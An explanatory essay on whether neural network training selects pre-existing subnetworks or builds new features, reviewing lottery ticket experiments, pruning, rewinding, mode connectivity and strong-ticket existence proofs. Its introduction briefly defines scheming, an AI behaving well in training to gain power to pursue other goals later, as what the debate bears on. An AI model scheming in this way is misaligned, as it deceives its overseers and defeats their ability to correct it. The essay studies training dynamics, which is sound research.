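# Does neural network training select among existing subnetworks or build new ones?

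## What would it mean for training to select rather than build?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and the network does nothing useful until it is trained. The same network can then read handwritten digits or write a paragraph of prose.

Researchers give different accounts of how training turns a random network into a trained one. On one account, the random network already contains useful pieces, and training finds and strengthens them. On another, training selects a whole function from those the network can express, much as someone might by drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw fit the data. On a third, training builds pieces that the starting network did not have. Some arguments about the goals of trained AI systems depend on which account is right, including arguments about scheming,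 which means behaving well in training in order to keep or gain the power to pursue other goals later.

"Select" has at least three meanings in this dispute, and it is easy to mistake evidence that training selects in one sense for evidence that it selects in another.

### Weights, steps and parts

A network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. A two-layer network has one hidden layer and one output layer:

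f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x)

Here x is the input, each w is the list of incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and each a is that neuron's output weight. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together, and θ₀ stands for their random starting values, called the initialization.

Training needs a score. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the loss as the network's function followed by a second function that measures the discrepancy between prediction and correct label. Calculus gives the gradient, which says how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and every weight then takes a small step the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with one training example, or a small batch, at a time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step as

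θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and η is the step size. Plain SGD does nothing else. "Selecting" and "building" are two descriptions of what many thousands of these steps add up to.

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in a hidden layer, responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, also requires that the feature's activity predict the presence of some concept and have a causal effect on how the network responds to it. The term is still used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies four different objects called features, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit. A circuit is a group of connected features and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation.

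A subnetwork is what remains of a network when you set some weights to zero and keep the rest. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, write it as f(x; m⊙θ). Here θ is the list of weights, the mask m is a list with a zero or one for each weight, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives a concrete example of what a part can be. Its network classified coloured handwritten digits and had 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. The experimenters froze the hidden layers and refitted only the output weights, once to name the digit and once to name the colour, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Only four neurons remained in use, three for the digit and one for the colour. The experiment locates parts in a trained network, but it doesn't show whether those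 four neurons were in any way special before training.

### The same function from different weights

The weights determine the function, but many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with everything attached to them, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a hidden layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply. One layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weight also leaves every output unchanged.

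Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different random starts led to six distinct solutions, in two families that computed different functions. They also showed that two wider networks can compute exactly the same function while their hidden layers group the inputs in nearly unrelated ways. Networks with different functions can also have closely matching hidden layers. So without further argument, we can't draw conclusions about a network's parts from which functions training reaches.

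### Three senses of selection, and building

Selection of parts means that training keeps and amplifies components already present in the particular random network it starts from. The best-known source of this idea is Frankle and Carbin. Under their lottery ticket hypothesis, a random network contains a small subnetwork that could train alone and do as well as the full network. Their claim about selection is a separate "untested conjecture" that SGD seeks out and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights.

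Selection of functions concerns a different set of candidates. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, start from P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. This is the prior over functions. Now draw random weights many times and throw away every draw that gets any training example wrong, a procedure that goes here by the name of guess and check. Among the survivors, a function f turns up with probability

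P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where S is the training set and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit it. Training selects functions, in this sense, if it arrives at each fitting function about as often as guess and check would. The candidates are functions that the architecture could express under some setting of its weights. They need not be sitting in the network at hand.

The idea of selection by behaviour comes from discussions of reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores a system's actions. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions. A pattern is selected when it gains influence. If grabbing trash earns reward, for example, training strengthens whatever circuit made trash-grabbing more likely. The essay uses "implicit priors" to mean everything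 other than this selection pressure that makes some patterns more likely than others. Under this definition, a selected pattern need not have existed at random initialization. Patterns that produce the same actions also receive the same reward, and a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes afterwards.

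Building means that training creates hidden features that the starting network lacked. This definition needs a threshold for how closely a neuron must match a feature before the network counts as having it, since a large enough random layer will have some neuron that responds a bit like almost any feature.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take inputs of two numbers and a hidden layer of three ReLU neurons, with these random incoming weights:

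A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (−0.6, 0.8), C = (−0.8, −0.6)

The output weights start at 1 for A and 0 for B and C. In the two training examples, the input (1, 0) should give 0 and the input (0, 1) should give 1. At the start, only A affects the output, and the network outputs 0.8 for the first input and 0.6 for the second.

Hold the hidden neurons fixed and train the output weights alone. On (1, 0) neuron A produces 0.8 and the others nothing. On (0, 1) A produces 0.6, B produces 0.8 and C nothing. A perfect fit therefore needs

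0.8·a_A = 0 and 0.6·a_A + 0.8·a_B = 1

so a_A must fall to 0 and a_B must rise to 1.25. Gradient descent on the output weights settles exactly there, and C never receives any gradient at all. The outcome is a mask that deletes A and C, plus a volume knob turned up on B. This is selection of parts in its purest form. Zhao's monograph calls a network of this kind a random-features model.

Now go back to the start, hold the output weights fixed instead, and let the hidden weights move. B and C have output weight 0, so they get no gradient and stay put. For A, taking the loss as half the squared error, the gradient on an example is the error times the output weight times the input. With a step size of 0.5, the example (1, 0) has error 0.8, and the SGD step is

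(0.8, 0.6) − 0.5 × 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0.6)

The network then outputs 0.6 for the example (0, 1), an error of −0.4, and the next step moves A to (0.4, 0.8). Each further pass through the two examples halves the remaining error, taking A to (0.2, 0.9), then (0.1, 0.95), and so on towards (0, 1). The neuron turns from 37 degrees towards 90. Training has built a neuron that responds to the second input number alone, which no neuron in the starting network did.

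Both networks fit the data, but whether they compute the same function depends on which inputs are compared. After training, the first computes ReLU(−0.75x₁ + x₂) and the second computes ReLU(x₂). If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", they agree on the new inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) but disagree on (1, 1), where the first outputs 0.25 and the second outputs 1. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels a network gives on a chosen test set, so "the same function" in their work always means the same labels on that set.

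In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) compared small and large initial weights in a student network whose weights were all free to change. They trained it on data generated by another network with three hidden neurons. The student's neurons moved to the directions of those three neurons when its initial weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. Training loss ended near zero in both cases. The pattern with large weights is called lazy training, in which the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialization.

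Finding a good neuron among random ones is much easier in two dimensions than in many. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (2022) proves that, with d input dimensions, 2(2/ε)ᵈ ln(1/δ) random neurons are enough for at least one to point within a distance ε of a wanted direction, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε at 0.1, which is about 6 degrees, and δ at 1%, that comes to roughly 3,700 neurons in two dimensions and 94 trillion in ten. The bound is higher than necessary (143 neurons would be enough in two dimensions), but the number needed does grow exponentially with d. A defender of selection can reply that a useful part may be a combination of many mediocre neurons rather than a single excellent one.

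### Why the senses come apart

A still smaller case shows that training can select functions while building every part. Take one neuron that points in a random direction, and count its firing as a "yes". It should stay silent on (1, 0) and fire on (0, 1). It does this when its direction is between 90 and 180 degrees, which is a quarter of the circle. Guess and check draws directions until one lands in that quarter. In half of that quarter, below 135 degrees, the neuron also fires on the new input (1, 1).

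Guess and check can be replaced with a rule that turns a wrong neuron the shorter way round until it gets both examples right. In runs where the neuron starts out wrong, the rule has to make the feature. Half of these runs stop at the 90-degree edge, where the neuron fires on (1, 1), and half stop at the 180-degree edge, where it does not. This is the same split as under guess and check, even though the rule never selects a part.

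Guess and check and the turning rule don't match on every input. On (1, 2), guess and check gives a "yes" about 70% of the time, while the turning rule still gives one 50% of the time. It is just as easy to select parts without matching guess and check. One way is to draw a hundred random neurons and, of those that get both examples right, keep the one pointing nearest to (0, 1). No weight changes, so this is purely selection of parts, but the chosen neuron fires on (1, 1) almost always, whereas one found by guess and check would fire half the time. All of these procedures keep or change a neuron according to its outputs, so in a broad sense they all select by behaviour.

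### What one would measure

The accounts differ in what they lead one to expect from three measurements.

| Account | Can one identify the final parts at the start? | Does random sampling reach the same functions as often? | How far do hidden features move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of parts | Yes, better than chance | No prediction | Little; neurons grow or shrink more than they turn |
| Selection of functions | No prediction | Yes, approximately | No prediction |
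| Selection by behaviour | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Building | Not as finished features | No prediction | Far |

Each of these measurements can mislead. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out that whether a trained network contains a small subnetwork that does the whole job is a separate question from whether that subnetwork had lucky starting weights. Testing for luck requires comparing the original starting weights with fresh random ones. Starting features alone may also not determine the outcome. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes neurons that began with identical features and identical contributions to the output but took on different roles because their weights were scaled differently. Finally, the starting features have to be measured before the first training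 step. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves, under assumptions about the data, that some neurons very probably represent good features after a single gradient step, so even a slightly late measurement could make features built by training look as if they were there from the start.

Comparing functions requires training many networks. Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million per experiment and counted how many learned each function.

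Distance alone is a misleading measure of how much training has changed a neuron. Scaling neuron B's weights from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.75, 1) leaves its feature unchanged, so the direction of a neuron's weights is more informative than their size.

A single network can also fit two rows of the table at once. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) proposes dynamics in which neurons that happen to start slightly better aligned with the task get larger updates and align further, while most of the others stay near where they began. An observer could predict at the start which neurons are likely to become most aligned, even though their final features are not yet present.

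## What do winning lottery tickets show about the network before training?

The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about what a random network contains, to which Frankle and Carbin added a conjecture about what training does with those contents.

The hypothesis has an exact form. Train the whole network from θ₀, and note the step j at which its loss on held-out validation data is lowest, along with its accuracy a on test data at that step. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask m such that the subnetwork m⊙θ₀, trained alone, reaches its own lowest validation loss at a step j′ with test accuracy a′, where

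j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

and m keeps only a small fraction of the weights. A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a winning ticket. It has to learn at least as quickly as the full network and end up at least as accurate.

Frankle and Carbin conjecture that SGD seeks out and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, which would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones. A hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion subsets of ten neurons, and a layer of 200 has about 22 quadrillion, so the wider layer is far more likely to contain a well-initialized subset. But they also cite a proof that SGD reaches the lowest possible loss in any sufficiently wide two-layer network, and they leave open whether a winning ticket is necessary or sufficient for SGD to do so.

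Only the conjecture is about how ordinary training works. A network may contain a small subnetwork that could learn the task by itself, but it doesn't follow that this subnetwork does the learning when the whole network is trained. The two claims are easy to confuse. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), for example, infers from winning tickets that useful sparse structure is "already latent in the dense initialisation", at least in the settings where people have found tickets, and that practical training therefore resembles identifying a subnetwork that already exists.

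### Finding a ticket

The usual way to find a winning ticket is iterative magnitude pruning. It works as follows.

1. Draw random weights θ₀ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Among the weights still in use, set the 20% with the smallest absolute values to zero for good, and record this in the mask.
4. Put every remaining weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

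After n rounds, the fraction of weights left is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 11% after ten rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Each round is a complete training run, so getting a small network this way takes a lot of compute. One can also do all the pruning in a single round, but Frankle and Carbin found that repeated pruning gave smaller tickets that learned faster.

They ran the procedure on Lenet, a small network for reading handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moderately pruned tickets did better than the full networks they came from. The percentages in brackets are the shares of weights remaining at the best result.

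| Network | Weights | Speed of learning, relative to the full network | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | about 1.6 times (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

Lenet tickets fell back to the full network's accuracy when 3.6% of the weights remained. The convolutional tickets stayed above it down to about 2%.

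To test whether the starting weights matter or only the mask does, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random weights. With new weights, Lenet's accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights remained, whereas with the original weights it didn't fall until 2.9% remained. At the 21% level, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the re-randomized version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The results were less clear for Conv-2 and Conv-4, where the re-randomized networks maintained or even improved their accuracy under moderate pruning.

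This control is the main evidence that tickets have lucky starting weights. Frankle and Carbin also found that the weights in a winning ticket moved further during training than the other weights did. I would expect some of this from the method alone, because pruning keeps the weights that end up large and most random weights start small. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that a ticket is nearly finished before training, like neuron B in the earlier worked example, which needed only a larger output weight.

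### Why larger networks need a later start

The procedure worked less well on deeper networks. On VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, the pruned subnetworks did no better than re-randomized ones at the usual learning rate (step size) of 0.1. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets by raising the learning rate slowly from zero over the first 10,000 steps. With this warmup, VGG-19 tickets were more accurate than the full network with as little as 1.5% of the weights. On a smaller residual network, they tried various settings but found no winning tickets at the original learning rate.

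In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) changed step 4 of the recipe. They reset the surviving weights to their values after the full network's first k training steps, rather than to their values at step 0. With this change, called rewinding, they found subnetworks that matched the full network's accuracy even for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

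To explain why a few steps made such a difference, they took a network at step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders. Then they mixed the weights of the two trained copies, W₁ and W₂, in every proportion and measured the error E of each mixture:

barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, there is no rise in error on the straight line between the two copies, and they are said to be linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues called the network at step k stable if the barrier came out below two percentage points. The order of the data then no longer affects which connected region of good solutions the network ends up in.

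Among the full networks they tested, only LeNet was stable from the start. For the others, mixtures of the two copies did no better than random guessing. ResNet-20, a small residual network, became stable after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, and ResNet-50 not until 20% of the way through training. The pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, at step 500 for ResNet-20 and 5.5% of the way through for ResNet-50. They began to match the full networks' accuracy at about those points.

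The pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy when trained from its original weights at step 0, 2.4 points below the full network. The same pruned network reached 73.4% with re-randomized weights, and a randomly pruned network reached 73.1%. Neither the mask nor the starting weights gave a useful advantage here.

Linear mode connectivity offers an explanation for this. Pruning fits the mask to the solution that one training run reached. If a different data order can make the next run end in a different region, the mask may be useless there. Once the network is stable, retraining returns to the region the mask was fitted to.

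The need for rewinding considerably weakens the selection account. By step 500, at 128 images a step, ResNet-20 has processed 64,000 images, more than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. ResNet-50's subnetworks needed about five passes through ImageNet. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks "winning tickets" because their weights are no longer random, and describe them as emerging early in training. Large networks may still contain tickets at step 0 that magnitude pruning fails to find. The hypothesis is only that a good mask exists, so a failed search neither refutes nor supports it.

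### What the mask carries back

Even in small networks, winning tickets are problematic as evidence about the untrained network, because the procedure for finding them computes the mask from trained weights and then applies it to the untrained ones. The mask therefore adds information from the end of training to the untrained network.

For Lenet, a mask that keeps 3.6% of 266,000 weights can hold up to about 59,000 bits of information. A ticket therefore combines a random network with a large amount of information about how training went, so it is unclear how much of its success to credit to the random network.

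In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared tickets with the "pruning solution", their term for the trained and pruned network that supplied the mask. They used a 95% sparse network on MNIST and an 80% sparse ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and used rewinding only for the ResNet-50. For each mask, they trained five networks from the ticket's weights and five from random weights.

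Training brought the tickets back to the pruning solution. On MNIST, they started closer to it than randomly initialized networks did (a distance of 13.6 in weight space, against 17.5) and finished more than three times as close. On ImageNet, they finished more than five times as close. There was no loss barrier on the straight line from a trained ticket to the pruning solution, but there was one on the line from a randomly initialized network.

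The trained tickets and the pruning solutions also learned similar functions. On ImageNet, a trained ticket gave a different label from the pruning solution for 9.4% of test images. The figure was 20.3% for networks with the same mask but random starting weights, and 16.2% for networks pruned from other random starts. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from. They suggest that much of the credit belongs to the pruning algorithm rather than the ticket's starting weights.

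On this view, a ticket's initial weights are lucky only relative to its mask. They lie closer to the pruning solution than fresh weights do because that solution was trained from them. If the network had started from other weights, training would have reached a different solution, pruning would have produced a different mask, and those other weights would have looked lucky instead. The re-randomization control can't distinguish this kind of luck from the kind the conjecture requires, in which certain weights were better suited to the task before training.

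Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out what information the mask provides to the rewound network. Setting weights to zero confines the network to a smaller space where only the remaining weights can vary. They found that, at higher sparsities, a round of pruning succeeded if this space intersected the connected region of good solutions around the previous round's solution, and failed otherwise. The mask therefore identifies which weights can be zero while leaving a good solution within reach.

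Retraining can use this information because SGD can still reach the same region after the weights are perturbed. Paul and colleagues moved the rewound network in a random direction, by the same distance that the next round of pruning would have moved it. In every case where pruning succeeded, the perturbed network still trained into the same connected region, so the precise values of the weights at that point can't matter very much.

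The same geometry explains why one has to prune gradually. Let D be the number of weights left, and let R be the distance that pruning moves the trained network. In each direction i, let rᵢ be how far one can move from the solution before the error exceeds what one is willing to accept. The radius rᵢ is large where the error surface is flat and small where it is steep. If the surface is roughly bowl-shaped, a random smaller space is likely to hit the good region when its dimension is above

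d* = D − Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

Suppose there are 1,000 weights, with R = 1. If 800 directions are flat, with radius 3, and 200 are steep, with radius ⅓, the sum is 800 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.1 = 740. Then d* is 260, and up to 74% of the weights could be removed in one round. If the radius of the flat directions shrinks to 1, the sum falls to 420 and the limit to 42%. Paul and colleagues found that the surface does become steeper as pruning continues. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than the formula's limit, because small weights tend to lie along flat directions.

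They also found that the repeated retraining serves to spread the sizes of the weights out again after each cut, which produces new small weights to remove. This doesn't require going back to the original weights. A variant that keeps the trained weights and only restarts the learning-rate schedule also finds matching subnetworks, and its masks even work when applied to the rewound network.

Researchers disagree about whether a ticket remains in the same region as the full network. Paul and colleagues found that each round's solution was connected to the next, but that barriers sometimes separated the full network's solution from the sparsest one. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found that the barrier between the full solution and the ticket stays low if one corrects for the drop in variation in neurons' activity that mixing weights causes.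 If they are right, a ticket is a closer copy of the full network's solution than earlier work suggested.

### Signs, shuffled masks and borrowed masks

Other experiments change one property of a ticket at a time. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) re-randomized the weights of tickets but kept each weight's original sign. The tickets still trained well, so most of what matters about the starting weights is their signs. In a LeNet ticket with 3.6% of the weights, the signs amount to about 9,600 bits, compared with up to 59,000 bits in the mask. Zhou, Lan and colleagues also found that choosing which weights to set to zero can achieve part of what training does, and that some subnetworks perform far better than chance with no training.

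Researchers are still studying the importance of signs, as in *Find A Winning Sign: Sign Is All We Need to Win the Lottery* (2025). Their importance could support selection, because a pattern of signs roughly describes a feature. A neuron with a positive weight on one input and a negative weight on another already responds to something like their difference. Evci and colleagues instead argue that changing the weights' magnitudes but keeping their signs is a small enough change that the ticket can still reach the old solution, and that any other change that small would work as well. Shuffling the weights is a larger change, and it ruins the ticket.

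For some networks, neither the particular weights nor the particular mask seems to matter much. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tested tickets in networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The original tickets performed best in every configuration. But for two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, drawing new weights gave comparable accuracy, and so did shuffling the mask within each layer. Both changes preserve the share of weights kept in each layer, so at least part of what pruning finds is a sensible share for each layer, which does not depend on lucky weights.

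Another group had reported early on that VGG-19 could be pruned by up to 80%, retrained from new random weights, and still match the full network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this at that level of pruning, and found that the original starting weights mattered only when they pruned further.

Adnan and colleagues asked why a mask fails when someone moves it to a network with different starting weights. Hidden neurons can swap places, so the one that detects some edge might be number 7 in one trained network and number 21 in another. A mask made for the first network would cut the wrong connections in the second. To correct for this, they trained both full networks, paired up neurons that responded similarly to the training images, and reordered the mask to match. They then rewound the second network to an early point in its training and trained it with the reordered mask.

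With 10% of the weights left, reordering the mask raised ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.7% to 89.4%, compared with 91.2% for the ticket the mask came from. On CIFAR-100, reordering raised the accuracy of a network four times as wide from 71.1% to 72.5%, compared with 75.4% for the ticket. Reordering therefore recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy in both cases. The match improved in wider networks, where pairing neurons works better, but a substantial gap remained on ImageNet.

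Much of what a mask holds is a pattern of connections that other networks can also use, once their neurons have been matched to those of the original network. This counts against the view that a mask marks out the lucky weights of one particular network. However, the pattern has to fit a network that is only partly trained. If any neuron could still have taken on any role at the rewinding point, reordering the mask should have made no difference. It did make a difference, so the neurons must already have been tending towards their later roles. This is evidence of a head start at the rewinding point, but not at initialization. When Adnan and colleagues went back to random weights, neither the reordered masks nor the ordinary tickets worked well.

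### The best case for the conjecture

A defender of the conjecture can accept most of this but reply that the information the mask carries back from the end of training may already have been implicit in the starting weights. Lenet is stable from step 0, so its starting weights and the training data together determine which region it ends up in, regardless of data order. Pruning would then reveal an outcome that was already determined at initialization.

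I don't think this argument is enough to defend the conjecture, because an outcome can be settled in advance before any of its parts exist. In the worked example, the final direction of neuron A was predictable, but training still had to build the feature. Supporting the conjecture would require looking inside the starting network and finding that the weights that later matter were already better suited to the job.

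In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied networks small enough for their weights to be interpreted directly. The task was to answer "yes" if at least one of several clauses was true, where a clause is true when all four of its yes-or-no inputs are on. Trained networks solve it with recognisable patterns of positive and negative weights. A neuron that gives evidence for "yes" has four positive weights on the inputs of a clause, and one that gives evidence against has one positive and three negative. Such a pattern might form at any pairing of a neuron with a clause, and one can count how many of the four weights had the wrong sign for it before training.

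In a full network with 32 hidden neurons, 39% of all these places started with at most one wrong sign, compared with 59% of the places where a finished pattern later formed. Ordinary training, without pruning, was therefore more likely to form finished patterns in places that were already close. This result comes closer to the conjecture than the other evidence described here.

Winning tickets also tended to form patterns where near-complete ones already existed. Bebchuk and Shavit used the trained network to choose a mask that kept half of the first-layer weights, reset those weights to their starting values, and compared the result with a random mask of the same size. Under both masks, about 37% of places overall had near-complete patterns at the start. But among the places where patterns formed during training, 69% were near-complete at the start for the ticket, compared with 55% for the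 random mask. The ticket reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the random mask and 77.1% for the full network.

Training also involved plenty of building. By the same figures, about four in ten of the full network's finished patterns formed in places that began with two or more wrong signs. Many promising places never developed a finished pattern, especially on neurons where several patterns were competing for room. When the ticket retrained, it often formed a pattern on a different neuron from the one the full network had used. Bebchuk and Shavit call the process "structured selection", but they warn against thinking of a ticket as a finished circuit already present in the initial weights. They also say that their results concern small networks computing Boolean formulae and may not extend to anything larger.

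Other work supports the more modest idea that training concentrates on part of the network. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* notes that many studies have found that, in some regimes, some hidden neurons learn the structure of the data while the others "take a back seat". That fits the conjecture, but it would also fit a process in which those neurons learned the structure because of the order of the data, or only because they were slightly ahead early on.

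A more direct test would train the full network. One could find a ticket by pruning, restore the network's initial weights, re-randomize only the ticket's weights, and train the whole network again. If the conjecture is right and good subsets are scarce, the network should learn more slowly or less well. If it learns just as well, then either good subsets are so common that losing one makes no difference, or training never depended on a well-initialized subset. The pruning experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they train the ticket alone.

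## Does an untrained network already contain a working solution?

Unlike a winning ticket, which still has to be trained, a strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs the task with its weights at their random starting values. Finding one only requires choosing the mask, which determines which weights to keep. Researchers have found such subnetworks by experiment and have proved that a large enough random network almost certainly contains them.

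### Masks on untrained networks

The first examples came from work on winning tickets. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, pruned the smallest weights, and applied the resulting mask to the original random weights. With no further training, the masked network classified almost 40% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the mask favoured large weights whose sign had stayed the same during training, accuracy rose to about 80%.

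Those masks still came from a trained network. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues never trained the weights. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network and used SGD to adjust the probabilities. The resulting masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 98.0% and 76.5% when they also scaled up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones and replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

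Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, designed a better search, called edge-popup. Each weight w keeps its random value for good but also has a score s, which does change. On every pass, the network uses only the weights whose scores are in the top k% of their layer. The algorithm then updates all the scores, including those of weights not in use:

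s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here L is the loss, Z is the output of the neuron where the connection starts, I is the total input to the neuron where it ends, and α is the step size. Ordinary SGD would change the weight itself, by −η · (∂L/∂I) · Z. The score update is the same expression multiplied by w, so a score rises when an SGD step would move that weight further from zero and falls when it would move the weight towards zero. The search learns from the data as ordinary training does, but it can only add or remove connections.

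On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the 69 million random weights in a Wide ResNet-50, a large image network. The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Each random weight was a fixed constant with a random sign. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was 68.0%.

In smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher when there were more possible masks to choose from. The search worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where there are far more possible masks than near 0% or 100%. It also worked better in wider networks, even when the subnetwork stayed the same size. In a wide enough version of Conv-6, a subnetwork with half of the untrained weights did as well as the whole network after ordinary training.

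### Why a good mask exists

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof that strong tickets exist. Take any target network F with l layers of ReLU neurons and suitably bounded weights. Now take a random network G with 2l layers, whose width is a polynomial in the size of F, the number of inputs, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, some mask turns G into a network G̃ with

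|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x of length at most 1. G̃ also needs only a constant factor more weights than F has.

The proof approximates each weight in F separately, using random neurons that happen to have nearly the right value. This takes many random values. The number needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε, so halving the error ε means drawing at least twice as many.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* that far fewer random numbers are needed if several can be added together to approximate each target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.81, 0.47, 0.14 and −0.26. The nearest single number is 0.14, which is off by 0.16. But 0.62 + 0.47 − 0.81 = 0.28, which is off by 0.02.

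The advantage grows quickly, because each extra number doubles the number of subsets. Twenty numbers have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million. If the numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, the sum of a random subset has a variance of 20/6 and is roughly normal, with a density of about 0.22 near zero. The average number of subsets whose sum lands within ε of a modest target is therefore about

2²⁰ × 2ε × 0.22

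which is about 4,600 for ε = 0.01. Near zero, neighbouring sums are typically about four millionths apart, while the twenty numbers themselves are about a tenth apart.

A high average doesn't prove that every target has a good subset, since the subsets share numbers and an unlucky draw might leave some targets without one. Pensia and colleagues address this with a theorem that George Lueker proved in 1998. It shows that, for some constant C, drawing C·log(2/min(ε, δ)) random numbers is enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of some subset's sum.

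A mask can carry out this addition inside a network. Suppose a network has one input x, a hidden layer of linear neurons with random incoming weights aᵢ, and output weights that all equal 1. If the mask keeps only the neurons in a subset S, the output is x times the sum of the aᵢ in S, so if that sum is nearly w, the output is nearly w·x. With ReLU neurons, one set of neurons has to handle positive inputs and another negative ones, and the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights replaces aᵢ in the sum. Repeating this for every weight in a target layer approximates the whole layer. Each target layer requires two random layers, which is why G has twice the depth of F.

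For a target of width d, the random network then needs a width of only d·log(dl/min(ε, δ)), up to a constant factor. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata independently found another logarithmic bound in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020). They drew most weights close to zero so that they could use a mask to build each target weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like binary digits. For a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, their bound is 630 random neurons per target weight, compared with 2 × 10¹⁵ under the earlier bound of Malach and colleagues.

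*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists later proofs for convolutional and residual networks, and one in which the random network needs only one extra layer rather than twice the depth.

### Keeping weights and keeping neurons

These proofs depend on being able to remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues also proved that removing only whole neurons from a two-layer network is equivalent, up to a polynomial increase in width, to the random-features model, in which only the output weights train. They cite a proof that such a model can't approximate even a single ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs unless it has exponentially many neurons or exponentially large output weights.

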